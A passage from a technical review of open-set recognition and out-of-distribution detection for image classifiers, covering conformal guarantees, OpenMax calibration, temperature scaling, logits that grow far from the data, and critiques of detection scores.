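Their main method gives a guarantee instead of a probability. It computes a conformal p-value for each input. If the system treats an input's class as already seen whenever the p-value is at most 5%, then at most 5% of all inputs will belong to a new class but be treated as seen. The method can use any classifier score, and the score doesn't have to be calibrated because the method uses only its ranks.

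### What a fitted tail measures

A curve fitted to known data gives, at best, a tail probability, which is the chance that a known input would be at least as extreme as the one observed. This differs from the probability that the input is unknown. Suppose only 1% of known inputs score as low as a particular image. If 1% of unknown inputs also score that low, the score doesn't change the chance that the image is unknown, which equals the share of unknowns among all inputs. If half of the unknown inputs score that low, the chance is 34% when unknowns make up 1% of inputs and 96% when they make up 30%.

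*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The values −2 and 2 are equally unusual for a known input, so even a perfect model of the known inputs would assign them the same density. If half of all inputs are unknown, however, an input at 2 has an 88% probability of being unknown, while an input at −2 has a 0.2% probability.

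Descriptions of OpenMax often omit this distinction. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls OpenMax's output "an EVT-calibrated estimate of the unknown-class probability" (EVT is extreme value theory). But the Weibull fit uses no unknown images, and the output depends on OpenMax's settings. For vector B, changing $\alpha$ from 4 to 2 lowers the output for "unknown" from 0.57 to 0.27, even with the same four Weibull values, image, network and share of unknowns. Tuning the settings on sample unknowns adds some of the missing information, but Bendale and Boult chose the settings by F-measure, which rewards correct decisions rather than accurate probabilities.

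If the Pareto fit is accurate, PostMax's output for an image is the share of known images with a lower ratio. The outputs for known images are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a known image with the median ratio gets 0.5. The output can look like the probability that the image is known, since it lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the score, but an operator who read it that way and rejected everything below 0.5 would reject half of the known images.

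### Calibration with unknown classes present

The standard way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out known data. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether it still works when unknown classes appear. They trained on six classes and tested on all ten, either thresholding the largest softmax output or using OpenMax. For comparison, they also trained networks on all ten classes. The ECEs before and after temperature scaling were:

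| Network and data | All classes known | Unknown classes, threshold | Unknown classes, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.069 → 0.011 | 0.346 → 0.230 | 0.335 → 0.197 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.070 → 0.012 | 0.357 → 0.269 | 0.369 → 0.268 |
| EfficientNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.032 → 0.012 | 0.373 → 0.275 | 0.334 → 0.151 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 0.009 → 0.006 | 0.220 → 0.204 | 0.224 → 0.218 |

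A network with an ECE near 0.01 on known classes can have an average confidence that differs from its accuracy by 0.2 or more once unknown classes appear. For example, suppose a classifier rejects nothing, has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on known inputs, and has 60% confidence on unknown ones, where every label is wrong. If 40% of the inputs are unknown, its average confidence is 78% but its accuracy is 54%, a gap that held-out data from the known classes cannot reveal.

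Lyu and colleagues conclude that OpenMax does not clearly improve calibration. The two measures disagree about this. With EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, OpenMax had a much lower ECE after temperature scaling, but its Brier score was worse (0.719 against 0.665, where lower is better). The Brier scores are hard to interpret, because Lyu and colleagues compute the probability of "unknown" as

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

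This product is largest when all the softmax outputs are equal. With six classes it cannot exceed 0.33, and with any number of classes it stays below 0.37. The formula therefore gives even an input with no evidence for any class a higher probability of being known than unknown.

Temperature scaling can also change how inputs rank by MSP, although it preserves the order of the logits within each input. For example, the logits (2, 0, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.71 and (5, 4.2, −5, −5) give 0.69. Dividing the logits by 2 changes the MSPs to 0.48 and 0.59, which reverses their order. The higher temperature adds more probability to the three zero logits combined than to the single logit of 4.2.

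Qian and colleagues measured both effects on five CIFAR-100 networks, with house numbers and photographs of classrooms as the unknown inputs. They scored inputs by the entropy of the softmax outputs, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE on known images and also improved AUROC. Replacing division by a constant with a more flexible curve reduced the ECE further, but AUROC was lower than with temperature scaling unless they limited the curve's slope. Without that limit, recalibration lowered the entropy for 60% of the house numbers on one network, making the network more confident about them. Better calibration on known classes can come with worse detection of unknown ones.

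### One calibration for both kinds of uncertainty

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about which known class is right from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. A system that thresholds a score treats the two separately, giving "unknown" a probability of 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, however close the score is to the threshold. The paper replaces this rule with an extra logit $\tau(u)$, where $u$ is any measure of how unusual the input is, such as the negative of MaxLogit. The constant $b$ is the special case in which $\tau$ ignores $u$.

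To learn $\tau$ without unknown images, they take a validation set of known images, relabel the 5% with the highest $u$ as "unknown", and fit a nonlinear curve that minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the classes plus "unknown". The table shows the ECE of the threshold rule and, in brackets, the change with unified calibration:

| Test images | $u$ from MaxLogit | $u$ from Mahalanobis distance |
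|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, known classes | 6.2% (−0.6) | 21.4% (−1.6) |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 48.0% (−0.4) | 67.4% (−0.2) |
| NINCO, unknown classes | 40.3% (−3.3) | 18.6% (−1.5) |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 51.8% (−2.4) | 33.1% (−0.9) |
| iNaturalist, unknown classes | 22.6% (−5.3) | 7.3% (−2.0) |

Unified calibration helps in every row, but large calibration errors remain. With MaxLogit, the ECE on NINCO is still 37%. Classification errors changed little on known images (from 25.2% to 25.4% with MaxLogit) and fell by 2.2 points on NINCO.

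The relabelling implicitly assumes that 5% of images are unknowns, because the curve is fitted to data in which that share is labelled "unknown". Those images are unusual members of known classes, so the extra output estimates the probability that an image belongs to that group. It would be the probability that the class is unknown only if real unknowns were equally common and had similar scores.

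The tests don't show whether a score is a probability that the class is unknown, because each test set contains either only known or only unknown classes. On a set with only unknown classes, a system that rejected every input with full confidence would have an ECE of zero. The Mahalanobis results show part of this effect, with lower errors than MaxLogit on unknown classes and higher errors on known ones. A test of the probabilities would mix known and unknown classes in several proportions.

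### Certainty far from the training data

A constant logit fails badly for inputs with very long feature vectors. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* explains why such inputs exist for networks built from ReLU and linear layers. These networks divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function plus a constant in each one. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logits and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the factor. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the top softmax output approaches 1.

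LayerNorm limits the size of the values that later layers receive. This keeps the logits bounded, so the top output cannot approach 1, though it can still be high. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it uses averages from training data and doesn't limit the values a new input produces.

The proposed remedy, PreLoad, adds an "unknown" logit that grows faster than the others:

$$z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i v_i\,\varphi_i^2 + b, \qquad v_i > 0$$

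With invented values of 0.2 for both $v_i$ and 0 for $b$, the toy image and longer vectors in the same direction get these probabilities of "unknown":

| Features | Constant logit of 4 | PreLoad's logit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| (4, 2) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (6, 3) | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| (20, 10) | 0.000 | 1.000 |

A proof for ReLU networks shows that, under mild conditions, "unknown" gets the highest probability for almost any input scaled up far enough. The proof doesn't establish how accurate the probabilities are at ordinary distances. At those distances, PreLoad relies on training the extra logit with a collection of outside images, so it isn't a post-hoc score.

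### Confident acceptance of similar classes

The opposite case, an unknown class that lies very close to a known one, is more common in practice. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measure how many unknown images the system accepts when the classifier gives them a softmax output of at least 0.9. On a set of bird species, thresholding MSP accepted 16% of all unknown images but 44% of these high-confidence ones.

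Better features did not stop the system from accepting confident unknown images. On aircraft models, Chen and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained network. With MSP, the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of confident unknown images it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. With the energy score, acceptance of confident unknown images rose from 93% to 98%. The thresholds were not matched, and each network has its own set of confident images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the features.

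Their own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the predicted class has enough similar training images near the input, and whether the features fit the overall pattern of known images. ViM, an earlier score, also measures that overall fit. With thresholds set to reject the same share of known images, the systems accepted these shares of the confident unknown ones:

| Test set | Known images rejected | MSP | Energy score | ViM | EGUR-A |
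|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, similar classes | 24% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

The measure is unfair to MSP because it tests whether MSP rejects images that were selected for having a high MSP. With any threshold at or below 0.9, MSP accepts all of them. The measure is fairer to the other scores, which still accept many of these images at thresholds that reject a quarter or more of the known ones.

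Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, trace high confidence on unknown classes to overlap between known and unknown classes in feature space. Where the classes overlap completely, no score can correctly give every input a probability near 0 or 1. If three out of four images with certain features show the known species and one shows its unknown relative, the calibrated probability of "unknown" is 25% for all of them. A classifier trained without images of the relative cannot learn that figure, and its softmax output for the known species can be 0.99.

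### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue against this whole family of methods in a position paper. They say that scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known label to give, and scores based on features measure whether the features are far from those of training images, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network does not need to learn what sets cats and dogs apart from airplanes in order to distinguish cats from dogs, so they see no simple fix.

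Their experiments show both kinds of mismatch. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of 54%. On ImageNet, the network was unsure how to label photographs that show several known objects, even though these images count as known. Scores based on logits separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Over 14 ImageNet networks and several collections of unknown images, the average FPR95 for such scores was above 60%.

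They also estimated how much of the failure comes from the features by training a linear classifier on features of both known and unknown images. Even with the largest network they tested, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult set of unknown classes. A nonlinear function of the same features might do better, so they go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. But the best ordinary scores performed well below this linear classifier, and the feature directions that helped most with one collection of unknown images often hurt with another.

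Some of their evidence concerns a different task. A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from a second collection, SNLI, at the usual threshold. SNLI uses the same three labels, so an open-set recogniser should accept them. Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which presents itself as complementary to the position paper, found a benchmark whose "unknown" set included a class from training. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

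Making a classifier more accurate does not always make it better at detecting unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection, but *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50 with 21 detection methods and found that detection improved with accuracy only at first, then got worse among the most accurate networks. Training methods that blend images or regularise heavily raised accuracy but made the largest logits of known and unknown images more alike.

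A better reply is that a score can be useful evidence without directly measuring whether the class is unknown. In the earlier example, a rejection multiplied the odds of "unknown" by 16, whatever the score was designed to measure. If unknown inputs become steadily more common relative to known ones as the score falls, a threshold is also the best decision rule that uses this score alone. However, this reply depends on which unknown inputs appear. Li and colleagues are right that training a classifier only on known classes can't guarantee this relationship or establish how strong it is.

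They end by calling for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, which they use, estimating this probability requires either assumptions about the unknown inputs or samples of them. Their test of an extra "unknown" class shows how much the result depends on which samples are used. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
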